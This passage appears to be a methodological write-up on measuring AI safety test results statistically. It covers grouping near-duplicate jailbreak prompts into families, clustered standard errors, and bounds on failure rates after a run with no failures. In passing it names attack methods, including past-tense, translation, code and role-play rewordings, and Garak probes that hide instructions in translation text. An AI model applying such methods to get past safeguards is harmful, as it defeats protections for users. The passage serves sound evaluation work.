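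The phrase "fake bank email" has 10 four-character shingles (fake, akeb, keba and so on), and "fake bank letter" has 11. They share five of the 16 distinct shingles, so their similarity is 5/16, or 0.31. With eight-character shingles, they share only "fakebank", and the similarity drops to 1/12, or 0.08.

Prompt length matters just as much. Suppose two prompts come from one template and differ only in a ten-letter name in the middle. With eight-character shingles, 17 shingles in each prompt contain part of the name. If the prompts are 400 characters long, they share 376 shingles out of 410, a similarity of 0.92. If they are 40 characters long, they share 16 out of 50, or 0.32. A cut-off of 0.80 would identify only the long pair as near-duplicates.

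Cosine similarity works on lists of numbers. For word counts, each position in the list stands for a word, and the number is how often the prompt uses it. For two lists a and b,

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

"Write a scam email" and "write a scam text" share three of their four words, so their cosine similarity is 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75. Much of that comes from "write" and "a", which may appear in half the prompts in the test. TF-IDF weighting reduces the influence of words that occur in many prompts. If "write" and "a" get a weight of 0.1 and the other words keep a weight of 1, the similarity falls to 1.02/2.02, or 0.50.

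Neither method detects translations or paraphrases that use new words. For those, the tester needs an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a text. Developers train this model to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The tester then compares the embeddings with the same cosine formula. For example, two embeddings shortened to two numbers each, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), have a similarity of 0.96. The embedding model must handle both languages well to match translations.

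All these methods can pair prompts that a tester would want to keep separate. "How can I spot a phishing email?" and "How can I write a phishing email?" have an unweighted cosine similarity of 0.86 because they share six of their seven words, but a good model should answer the first and refuse the second.

A test set's average similarity is a poor guide to how many near-duplicates it holds, because most pairs of prompts are unrelated even in a repetitive set. Kaur measured average similarities of only 0.18 with TF-IDF and 0.19 with embeddings within two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench looks much more repetitive when it is searched for close pairs.

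### Choosing a threshold

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of prompts in AdvBench and counted a prompt as unique if its similarity to every other prompt was below a chosen threshold. The percentages of unique prompts limit the number of families but don't determine it, because the remaining prompts could all belong to one large family or to many pairs. The table gives these limits for AdvBench's 520 prompts.

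| Similarity threshold | Unique prompts, approximate | Possible number of families |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 57 (11%) | 58 to 288 |
| 0.95 | 286 (55%) | 287 to 403 |
| 0.99 | 463 (89%) | 464 to 491 |

AdvBench could have fewer than 60 families or nearly 500, depending on the threshold. There is no generally accepted threshold, so Golchin and Wetter ran the same comparison on 520 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. At 0.85, nearly 94% of the GSM8K problems were unique, compared with 84% of HarmBench and 11% of AdvBench.

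A comparison set like this is a good way to check whether a threshold is so low that it groups almost everything, but it can't confirm that the pairs above the threshold are near-duplicates. Safety prompts reuse stock phrases and cover fewer subjects than math problems do, so some pairs above 0.85 may be different requests in similar language.

Angell and colleagues found that failure probabilities vary widely among rewordings of the same request. This is strong evidence against Golchin and Wetter's further argument that one prompt from each group is enough to test the model on that request. It is better to keep the near-duplicates in the test and label them as a family than to delete them.

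The rule for joining pairs into groups also affects the result. If prompt A is close to B, and B is close to C, a simple rule puts all three together, even when A and C have little in common. Requiring every pair in a group to reach the threshold prevents this but can split groups of real near-duplicates. Reading a few dozen pairs just above and just below the threshold quickly shows which mistake is more common in a given set.

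In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used eight-character shingles to compare 200 queries about chemical and biological hazards from their framework for testing dangerous capabilities. Of the 19,900 possible pairs, 155 had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.50. At a threshold of 0.80, 38 queries were redundant, leaving 162.

The 66 queries from a question set called ProtocolQA included near-duplicates, but the 134 queries from the other three sources had none. The ProtocolQA queries formed 28 groups. The three largest contained 12, 9 and 7 queries, and 18 contained only one. No two queries were identical, so a search for exact copies would have found nothing. The closest pair had a similarity of 0.974.

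Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 would also merge some of the groups. The 28 groups contain 143 pairs in total, so at least 12 of the 155 pairs above 0.50 must link queries in different groups.

Jin and colleagues conclude that an interval based on 200 independent queries is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. That would be right if FUSE counted each group once, but it averages over all the responses, so the group of 12 has 12 times the influence of a query that stands alone. If every group passes or fails as a unit, the variance grows by a factor equal to the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of queries, which is 486/200, or 2.43. The interval is then too narrow by a factor of √2.43, or 1.56, and the 200 queries give as much information as about 82 independent ones. The published factor of 1.11 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.16 within the groups, so it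 may be close to the truth but isn't the worst case.

A test for clustering that needs no threshold is the Hopkins statistic, which Llewellyn and colleagues calculated from embeddings. The tester picks some prompts at random and measures the distance w from each to its nearest neighbor. The tester then scatters the same number of random points over the same space and measures the distance u from each to the nearest prompt. The statistic is

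H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

H is near 0.5 for randomly scattered prompts. If the random points are typically three times as far from a prompt as the prompts are from each other, H is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Llewellyn and colleagues tested 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, and H ranged from 0.609, for HarmBench's copyright prompts, to 0.896, for world history questions from the exam benchmark MMLU.

These values are weaker evidence of near-duplicates than they seem. Many of the random points land where no ordinary sentence would, so almost any collection of real text will seem clustered by comparison. The statistic was also lowest for HarmBench's copyright prompts, even though Llewellyn and colleagues cite them as an example of highly discrete, well-separated groups. A high value is a good reason to look for families, but it doesn't show how many there are.

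They estimated the number of groups with a statistical model that infers the groups from embeddings and test results together. They then divided the number of prompts by the number of groups to get their overcounting factors of 1.3 to 5.6. The four prompt sets they used had only 36 to 64 prompts each. At a factor of 5.6, a set of 64 would hold about 11 independent prompts. Their model gives every group equal weight in the average, so the number of groups is a more natural measure of sample size in their model than in FUSE.

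### Checking the groups against failures

A test run with no failures can't show which prompts tend to fail together, so the tester has to use failures from an earlier version of the model or from other models. Stanford AIMS Lab's public dataset *Anthropic Red Team* has scores for 81 models on 995 prompts taken from human attempts to provoke harmful answers. The lab marks this set as saturated, so most of the useful failures probably come from the weaker models. The lab's *Do-Not-Answer*, also public, has harmfulness labels for six older models on 938 prompts.

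Suppose a test has 12 prompts in four proposed families of three, and an older model failed on three prompts, all in the same family. There are 220 ways to choose three prompts out of 12, and only four of them fall within a single family. If the families had nothing to do with failure, the chance of this result would be 4/220, or 1.8%. With more prompts and models, the tester can shuffle the family labels many times and count how often the shuffled families match the failures at least as well as the proposed ones.

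In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) used a related method on four benchmarks of reasoning and summarization. They made a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each model, then shuffled the results within each column. This keeps every model's average score but breaks any connection between prompts. On all four benchmarks, the real results formed clearer clusters than the shuffled ones, though the difference was small for news summarization. Some of that clustering could come from prompts that are hard for every model. Shuffling the family labels avoids this because each prompt keeps its own results.

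Text similarity did not reliably predict these shared failures. In Ailem and colleagues' data, prompts with similar text had similar results on only one benchmark, the news summaries. Another benchmark, ANLI, tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage, and includes people's notes on why a model got an answer wrong. Similar notes predicted similar results, but similar passages did not. In several notes, people attributed the error to the model's poor arithmetic, a weakness that could cause failures on passages about unrelated subjects.

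Safety tests may have the same problem. Kaur lists published attacks that put a request into the past tense, another language, a code or a role-play. A past-tense question about fraud and a past-tense question about poisons share almost no text, but a model with a weakness to past-tense requests could fail on both. A tester who groups prompts only by subject would count them as independent. This is another reason to save the template or attack method as a separate label.

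Prompts with similar text don't always share an outcome, and even identical prompts can produce different ones. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on the model Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. For 32% of the prompts, the verdict changed at least once. Paraphrases add differences in wording to this randomness, so a ρ of exactly 1 between single answers is unlikely unless the model almost always behaves the same way on a given request.

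*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* uses paraphrase clusters of borderline requests only, meaning prompts that three automatic classifiers gave a combined safety score between 0.30 and 0.70. For these requests, a small change in wording is most likely to change whether a model refuses. Refusal decisions may be much more uniform across paraphrases of plainly harmful requests.

Some apparent differences between near-duplicate prompts come from the scorer. When *The Instability of Safety* used a different model to judge the answers, the share of Llama's prompts with a changed verdict fell from 32% to 27.3%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gave Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, the same refusal in several wordings. The average scores were all above 0.95, but for some prompts, rewording the refusal moved the score by more than 0.9. A tester who sees one paraphrase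 pass and another fail should read both answers before putting the prompts in separate groups.

No single way of grouping prompts is always best. For both models in Llewellyn and colleagues' tests, on one set of attack prompts, groups based on word weights predicted unseen results better than groups drawn by people, but on another set they did worse. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) compared prompts by their text and by how they ranked different models, and found that each method picked up overlaps that the other missed.

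For a never-fail claim, it is safer to merge two groups of prompts if either their text or their failures suggest that they belong together. If the tester then counts each resulting group as one trial, merging too much makes the bound on the failure rate looser than necessary, but merging too little overstates the evidence from a run with no failures.

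## Estimating the failure rate when some prompts failed

Suppose a tester has sorted 400 prompts into 37 families. One family contains 40 versions of a single role-play template, and the other 36 contain 10 prompts each. The model fails on 20 prompts, all in the large family. The obvious estimate of the failure rate is 5%, give or take two percentage points.

Near-duplicates cause a separate error in each of those numbers. The margin is too small because its calculation assumes the 400 results are independent. In the 5%, the large family counts four times as much as any other, just because someone wrote more versions of it. Widening the margin does not correct this second error.

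### Prompt average and family average

The prompt average weights every prompt equally, which gives 20/400, or 5%. The family average is the mean of the families' failure rates. The model failed on half the prompts in the large family and none in the others, so the family average is 0.5/37, or about 1.4%.

Here the large family raises the prompt average, but a large family can also lower it. If the model had passed all 40 prompts in the large family and failed every prompt in two of the small ones, the prompt average would still be 5%, but the family average would be 2/37, or 5.4%. The gap can be much wider. If a developer adds 400 more wordings of a request that the model always refuses, the prompt average falls from 5% to 2.5% even though the model hasn't changed. The family average stays the same if those wordings join an existing family.

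The failure rate users experience depends on how often they send each kind of prompt, so neither average is right by default. In the example, the overall failure rate is half of the large family's share of use. It is 5% if that family's share is a tenth, 1.4% if it is one part in 37, and 0.05% if it is one part in 1,000. *DiagnosticIQ* keeps an imbalance in its maintenance questions, 58% of which concern air handling units, because those units are the most common equipment at most sites. It also reports a score that balances rules and equipment types. A tester without usage data can report both averages and the number of failures in each family, so that readers can apply their own weights.

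Removing duplicates changes the quantity being estimated as well as the precision of the estimate. A tester who keeps one random prompt from each family has switched from the prompt average to the family average, perhaps without noticing, and has also discarded information. There is a 50% chance that the model passed the prompt kept from the large family, in which case the reduced test shows no failures even though the full test had 20. Otherwise the estimated failure rate is 1/37, or 2.7%. Keeping all 400 prompts and averaging within each family, then across families, gives 1.4% every time.

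### The design effect

We can see how families affect the margin of error by scoring each failure as 1 and each pass as 0. One result then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n.

Within a family of m prompts, the results also vary together. Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p), so the variance of the family's failure count is

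mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

A test with n prompts has n/m such families. Adding their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the failure rate:

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 when ρ is 0 and m when ρ is 1, in which case a whole family gives only as much information as one prompt. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of prompts. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 widens an interval by about 22%, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates.

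Even a weak correlation matters when families are large. In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 with a ρ of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 290 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a ρ of 0.258 within prompts. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407.

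Those answers came from four models. The design effect is a correction for a single model's failure rate, and the study did not apply it when comparing the models. All four had answered the same prompts, so a difficult prompt affected them all and its effect largely canceled out of the comparison.

The effective number also depends on what counts as a failure. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which the same 1,000 rows of data were worth about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. If testers rate harm on a scale and count only answers above a cutoff as failures, they should calculate ρ from the passes and failures at that cutoff, because the correlation between the ratings can be quite different.

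### Estimating ρ from passes and failures

One way to estimate ρ is to look at how often prompts from the same family disagree. Two independent prompts give one pass and one failure with probability 2p(1 − p). Correlation reduces this to 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). If D is the observed chance of disagreement between a random prompt and a random partner from its family, then

ρ = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)).

In the example, all prompts within each small family had the same result. A random prompt has a 10% chance of belonging to the large family, where 20 of the other 39 prompts had the opposite result. D is therefore 0.1 × 20/39, or 5.1%. Two independent prompts would have different results 9.5% of the time, so ρ is 1 − 5.1/9.5, or about 0.46.

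When all families are the same size, this is almost exactly the estimate that Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) use for household surveys in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*. When family sizes differ, the estimate depends heavily on the weighting. The large family has 10% of the prompts but 780 of the 2,400 within-family pairs, and counting every pair equally would give a ρ of −0.75. Franco and colleagues set negative estimates to zero in their simulations, where all groups were the same size. Doing so here would treat the 400 prompts as independent.

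Family sizes vary here, and using their average in the design effect gives a much too optimistic effective number. The average is 10.8 prompts, which gives a design effect of 1 + 9.8 × 0.46, or 5.5, and an effective number of about 73. Many testers use the average when sizes vary, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes this as a reasonable approximation.

### Clustered standard errors

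A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered version for tests whose questions come in groups. It needs no separate estimate of ρ and no common family size. For pass-or-fail results, Miller's formula reduces to

SE = √( Σ (Fᵢ − mᵢp̂)² ) / n,

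where family i has mᵢ prompts and Fᵢ failures, and p̂ is the prompt average. Each term compares a family's failures with the number it would have at the average rate. If a family's results tend to go the same way, its difference is large, and squaring makes it count heavily.

At a 5% failure rate, we would expect two failures in the large family, but it has 20, a difference of 18. We would expect half a failure in each small family, but each has none, a difference of −0.5. The squared differences add up to 324 + 36 × 0.25 = 333, so the clustered standard error is √333/400, or 4.6 percentage points. The naive standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = √19/400, or 1.1 points.

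The ratio of the two variances, 333/19, gives a design effect of 17.5, so the effective number of prompts is 23 instead of the 73 calculated from the average family size. That calculation was wrong because it ignores where the failures are. Here they are all in the largest family, which contributes 324 of the 333 in the clustered variance. The average-size formula is useful for planning a test, before there are results, but the clustered formula is safer once there are.

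Miller compared the two standard errors on three public tests, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks the same math problems in ten languages. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they are calculated from Miller's ratios and the average group size.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Implied design effect | Implied ρ |
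|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that clustered standard errors on popular tests can be over three times the naive ones. Of these tests, MGSM is the most similar to a safety test with translated prompts. A ρ of 0.3 means that ten translations of a problem provided nearly as much information as three independent problems, although correct answers in math may not correlate across translations to the same degree as refusals.

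Anthropic advises grouping by "the unit of randomization", which in DROP is the passage and in a safety test is usually the template or seed request.

The clustered error tends to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that at least about 50 groups are needed. It says that with 11 to 20 groups, significance tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. The example has 37 families, and nearly all the variance comes from one of them, so even 4.6 points may be too low.

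Collecting more answers to the same prompts would not help much. In the example, a thousand answers per prompt would leave the clustered error at 4.6 points if the large family still failed half the time. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, since a different test might not have included a family like that. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this uncertainty data noise.

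Outsiders can rarely make these corrections. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures by AI developers and found that none reported how their test results depended on each other.

### Intervals for small or lopsided tests

With the clustered standard error, the usual 95% interval is 5% ± 8.9 points, or −3.9% to 13.9%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. Cutting the interval off at zero wouldn't fix the problem, because the formula assumes that the average follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies that assumption for averages of many independent results, but not for an average that depends on one family of prompts.

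Suppose one family in 50 fails half the time and the rest never fail. A test of 37 randomly chosen families would include none of the failing ones with probability 0.98^37, or 47%. The usual interval would then run from 0% to 0%. So an interval that should contain the true rate 95% of the time would exclude it at least 47% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, measured this kind of error by simulation. They generated test sets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 questions in groups of five, so the smallest had two groups and the largest had 60. For each size, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results from each. Each group's success rate differed from the overall rate by an amount that also varied, which gives a typical ρ of about 0.6. They then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true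 rate, at stated confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

On the small sets, both the plain and the clustered bell-curve intervals contained the true failure rate less often than they should. Only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups had the right coverage at every size. It had an advantage because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the model it assumes. When they tried mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the bell-curve ones. A more serious limitation for safety testing is that the true failure rates were spread evenly, so only about one simulated model in 20 had a rate below 5%. Good average coverage is therefore weak evidence that the intervals work when failures are rare.

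The method uses a beta-binomial model. Each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution around an overall rate θ, and prompts within a family fail independently at that family's rate. The computer tries thousands of combinations of θ and the spread of family rates, and weights each by how well it predicts the failures observed in every family. The resulting interval for θ allows for families that the test left out, and it can't go below zero.

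Franco and colleagues take a simpler route, which is to keep an ordinary interval for a proportion and replace n with the effective number. One of the two intervals they recommend is Wilson's:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This interval contains every failure rate that is statistically compatible with the result, judging each rate by the standard error it would imply, so it stays between 0 and 1. The table shows each method's result for the example, using Bowyer and colleagues' priors for the beta-binomial model.

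| Method | Average being estimated | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive standard error | Prompt | 5.0% | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| Clustered standard error | Prompt | 5.0% | −3.9% to 13.9% |
| Wilson with 23 effective prompts | Prompt | 5.0% | 1.0% to 22% |
| Beta-binomial model | Family | 2.6% | 0.3% to 8% |

The beta-binomial estimate is higher than the plain family average of 1.4% because its prior makes every overall failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, which pulls a low estimate upward.

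Kaur objects to putting an effective number into an exact formula such as Clopper and Pearson's, because the formula is defined for whole numbers of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. Franco and colleagues used fractional effective numbers in Clopper and Pearson's formula, and the interval was too wide when they supplied the true effective number, so the fractions do not seem to be the main danger.

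Estimating the effective number is the greater danger. Franco and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples for each of 648 combinations of settings, with samples of 30 to 280 people, groups of up to seven, true rates of 5% to 30% and ρ up to 0.25. When they estimated the effective number directly from each sample, every type of interval contained the true rate too rarely in clustered samples. The shortfall was greatest when the effective number times the true rate was small, and in the example that product is only about 1.1.

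Assuming a single ρ for the whole population improved coverage in the study by making the estimated effective number less erratic. This worked well with equal groups, but in the example it would again give 73 effective prompts. The study also excluded samples with an estimated variance of zero, so its results do not apply to clean runs.

### A model that also finds the families

All these methods take the families as known. Llewellyn and colleagues treat the number of families as one more unknown. Their model is hierarchical, meaning that it has one level for families and another for the answers within them. It works as follows:

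1. Draw a number of families, S, from a prior that expects about half as many families as prompts.
2. Give every prompt an embedding and merge the most similar prompts or groups until S groups are left.
3. Assume that all prompts in a group share one failure rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Draw a rate for each group from the values that fit its failures and passes.
4. Average the S rates, counting each group equally.
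5. Repeat this 10,000 times, and give more weight to the groupings that best explain the results. A grouping that mixes prompts that usually fail with prompts that usually pass gets little weight.

The weighted averages form a distribution for the failure rate, and its middle 95% gives an interval.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the model on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. The attacks ask for terminal control codes, tell a language model to repeat a word forever, hide instructions in a text for translation, or try to get JavaScript code that uses nonexistent packages. They collected 25 answers to each prompt from two models with 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia and Mamba. They then hid a fifth of the prompts at a time and predicted the hidden prompts' results from the rest.

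Using prompt families reduced the average prediction error by between 4% and 73% compared with methods that ignore them. The largest drop was on the control-code prompts and the smallest on the translation prompts, both with Mamba. But the researchers deliberately spread each human-labeled family across the hidden and visible prompts, so the model was predicting results for new members of families it had already seen, which is easier than predicting results for a new family.

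The control-code prompts also show that counting every prompt equally can bias a real failure-rate estimate in either direction. That method put Mamba's failure rate at 31% and Pythia's at 21%. The hierarchical model, using embeddings, lowered Mamba's rate to 26% and raised Pythia's to 24%. With families labeled by people, the rates were 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia, so Pythia now had the higher rate.

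Giving every family equal weight is the most debatable part of the model. It helps when the number of wordings in each family reflects only how someone happened to write the test, but it counts a rare request as much as a common one. A tester with usage data could change the weights in step 4 without changing anything else.

The interval also applies only to the families in the test, though it does reflect uncertainty about their failure rates and the grouping. For Mamba on the control-code prompts, the model's interval was 24% to 28%, narrower than the naive one of 22% to 40%. In the 400-prompt example, suppose the tester supplies the 37 families and collects 25 answers per prompt, with the large family still failing half the time. The model would estimate a failure rate of about 1.7%, with an interval of only 1.6% to 1.9%. Replacing the large family with another could change the estimate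 completely, and this interval, unlike the beta-binomial model's, doesn't account for that.

The flat prior in step 3 makes the estimate too high when there are few answers per family. With one answer per prompt, the model would assign each clean family of ten a failure rate of 1/12, or 8.3%. There are 36 such families, enough to raise the overall estimate to 9.5%, almost twice the prompt average. Llewellyn and colleagues' results show a similar effect. When they treated every JavaScript prompt as its own family, the estimate for both models was 7%, compared with the 4% they measured.

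The prior on the number of families would also need to change. For 400 prompts, its mean is about 201 families, and 95% of its weight lies between roughly 173 and 229. The procedure draws candidates from this prior, so it would never draw 37. Llewellyn and colleagues report that their results were stable under other diffuse priors, but their largest set had only 64 prompts.

They acknowledge that a single failure rate for a whole family is a simplification, and suggest letting the rate vary within families. Angell and colleagues tested rewordings whose failure probabilities often differed by several orders of magnitude, which is a strong reason to do so. If half the prompts in the large family always failed and the other half always passed, the single-rate model would tend to split them into separate families, even though they share a template.

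Pythia and Mamba date from 2023 and 2024, and both are tiny by current standards. By the simple count, 4% to 70% of their answers were failures, depending on the attack, which gives the statistical model plenty of data for inferring the prompt families. A current language model that fails once in a thousand answers would provide far fewer failures, and the grouping would then depend mostly on the embeddings and the prior.

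## Bounding the failure rate when no prompt failed

When no prompt fails, Llewellyn and colleagues' model can't identify which prompts belong together, and the other methods in the last section can't measure how strongly outcomes cluster. Suppose an AI model never fails on a test of 520 prompts, made up of 52 families with ten wordings each. If the prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.57%. The families must raise that bound, but we can't use the usual corrections to calculate by how much.

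### Why the usual corrections return zero

When no prompt fails, each family's observed and expected failure counts are both zero, so Miller's clustered standard error is zero. The naive standard error is also zero. The design effect, which is the ratio of the two variances, was 17.5 in the 400-prompt example, but here it is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

Many testers use a bootstrap instead. They draw 52 families at random from the 52 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculate the failure rate in that sample. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the rates shows how uncertain the original estimate is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) resamples whole clusters 10,000 times, because resampling single rows would treat them as independent. Resampling clusters is good practice when a test has failures, but when it has none, every resampled rate is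 zero and the spread can't show the uncertainty.

The bootstrap becomes unreliable even before the number of failures reaches zero. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 test items 1,000 times to check a statistical model of how often language models complied with harmful requests. In 26 of the resamples, the outcomes varied too little to fit the statistical model, and others gave erratic standard errors. For one effect, the usual formula gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, so the effect was significant at the 0.05 level only under the usual formula.

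The within-family correlation ρ has the same problem. The last section's formula estimates ρ from how often prompts in the same family disagree, and it also gives 0/0 when there are no failures. Setting ρ to zero instead assumes that all 520 prompts are independent, which is the assumption most favorable to the model, but the outcomes would look the same if ρ were 1.

A Bayesian model can still bound the failure rate because its prior supplies information that the outcomes can't. With Bowyer and colleagues' priors, the beta-binomial model gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below about 3.4% in this example, six times the bound for independent prompts. The median of ρ rises from 0.59 under the prior to about 0.72 after the clean run, even though no prompts failed together, because a clean run is more likely when ρ is high.

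### Correlation makes a clean run likelier

Let θ be the failure rate within one family, and suppose θ varies between families with mean p. Given θ, the wordings in a family pass or fail independently, so all m of them pass with probability (1 − θ)^m. We compare the average of this probability over families with (1 − p)^m, the probability if every family had failure rate p.

For m of 2 or more, (1 − θ)^m is a convex curve, meaning that it lies above each of its tangent lines. The tangent at θ = p gives

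(1 − θ)^m ≥ (1 − p)^m − m(1 − p)^(m−1) × (θ − p).

Now average both sides over the families. The mean of θ − p is zero, so the last term disappears and

mean of (1 − θ)^m ≥ (1 − p)^m.

The two sides are equal only if θ is the same everywhere or m is 1. With F independent families, the chance of seeing no failures is the left side raised to the power F, so it also exceeds what it would be if all prompts were independent.

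If every family fails 10% of the time, ten wordings from one family all pass with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. If half the families never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time, the average rate is still 10%, but the chance of ten passes rises to (1 + 0.8^10)/2, or 55%.

This proof covers correlation that comes from differences in θ. Kaur's broader statement, that any ρ above zero has this effect, isn't true for every pattern of failures. Suppose a family has three wordings, and all three fail together 1.2% of the time while exactly one fails 26.4% of the time. Each wording then fails 10% of the time and ρ is slightly positive (0.02), but all three pass 72.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% under independence. Patterns like this are contrived, and the more conservative bounds below cover them anyway.

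### A bound for a given correlation

To turn the inequality into a number, the tester has to assume how θ varies. The beta-binomial model draws it from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean is p = a/(a + b), and the correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Averaging (1 − θ)^m over that distribution gives the probability that a family of m prompts is clean:

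P(clean family) = product over j = 0, 1, …, m − 1 of [1 − p(1 − ρ)/(1 + (j − 1)ρ)].

Each factor is the chance that the next wording passes when the previous j have passed. The first wording fails with probability p. When ρ is 0.5 and all earlier wordings have passed, the second fails with probability p/2, the third with p/3, and the tenth with p/10. Each extra wording therefore adds less evidence than the one before. For small p, passing all ten gives about as much evidence as passing 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93, independent prompts.

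The upper bound is the value of p at which all 52 families would be clean 5% of the time. Each family must then be clean with probability 0.05^(1/52), or 0.944. Taking logarithms gives 2.93p ≈ 0.0576, so p is about 1.97%. Solving the full equation numerically gives 1.96%.

| ρ | Worth of ten wordings, in independent prompts | Chance of a clean run if p = 0.57% | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
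| 0 | 10 | 5% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 12% | 0.82% |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 27% | 1.33% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 42% | 1.96% |
| 1 | 1 | 74% | 5.6% |

The third column shows the effect of ignoring the families. If ρ is 0.5, a model that fails 0.57% of the time has a 42% chance of showing no failures in the test, but a tester who ignores the families would calculate 5%.

Lowering the bound with extra wordings takes many prompts. To get back to 0.57% with families of ten, the tester would need 75 families at a ρ of 0.1, 178 at 0.5 and 520 (5,200 prompts) at 1. Spreading the original 520 prompts over more families lowers the bound without adding prompts. With 260 families of two, the bound at a ρ of 0.5 would be 0.77% instead of 1.96%.

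These figures depend on the beta distribution as well as on ρ. If instead most families never fail and the rest all share one failure rate, that rate must be p + (1 − p)ρ. No other distribution of θ with the same p and ρ makes a clean run more likely. The proof uses the parabola that meets (1 − θ)^m at zero and is tangent to it at the shared rate. This parabola never falls below the curve between 0 and 1, and its average depends only on p and ρ. Under this distribution, the bound rises from 0.82% to 0.89% when ρ is 0.1, and from 1.96% to 2.9% when ρ is 0.5.

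A language model's failures can realistically be concentrated in a few families of prompts. In the 400-prompt example, the model failed half the time on one role-play template and never on the other families. A tester who suspects the model has a few serious weaknesses and no failures elsewhere should use the higher figures.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* used the beta-binomial model and a model that assumes independence to estimate how often language models misjudge answers, then compared both estimates with human labels. The independent model's intervals were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial model's on one of the two test sets, and it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial model underestimated it in 26 of them, which is a clear improvement but does not justify treating its bound as exact.

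### Choosing ρ without any failures

For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that one wording fails given that another from the same family has failed. The exact chance is p + (1 − p)ρ, which is close to ρ when p is small. A tester can therefore estimate ρ by judging what share of the other wordings in a family would fail if one did.

The best evidence about the correlation is usually an earlier version of the same model, run on the same prompts and scored by the same rule, if it failed often enough to give an estimate. Other models are the next best source. Published correlations can show what range is plausible, though the ones in this table come from tasks other than eliciting disallowed output. The last column gives the beta-binomial bound for the 520-prompt example at each correlation.

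| Source | What formed a family | ρ | Bound for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* | Ten runs on one fact | 0.077 | 0.77% |
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 answers to one prompt, from four models | 0.258 | 1.2% |
| Miller (MGSM) | Ten translations of one math problem | about 0.28 | 1.3% |
| Li and Ni | 16 versions of one multiple-choice question | at most 0.65 | at most 2.6% |

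The lowest value is from *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in records that an AI agent writes for itself. The highest is from *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026), which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. Li and Ni describe 0.65 as poor reliability because they wanted one version to be enough to measure a question's difficulty. For someone interpreting a test with no failures, 0.65 is a strong correlation, and ten wordings would count as only 2.2 independent prompts. The maintenance questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, with an average ρ of 0.896, would raise the bound to 4.3%.

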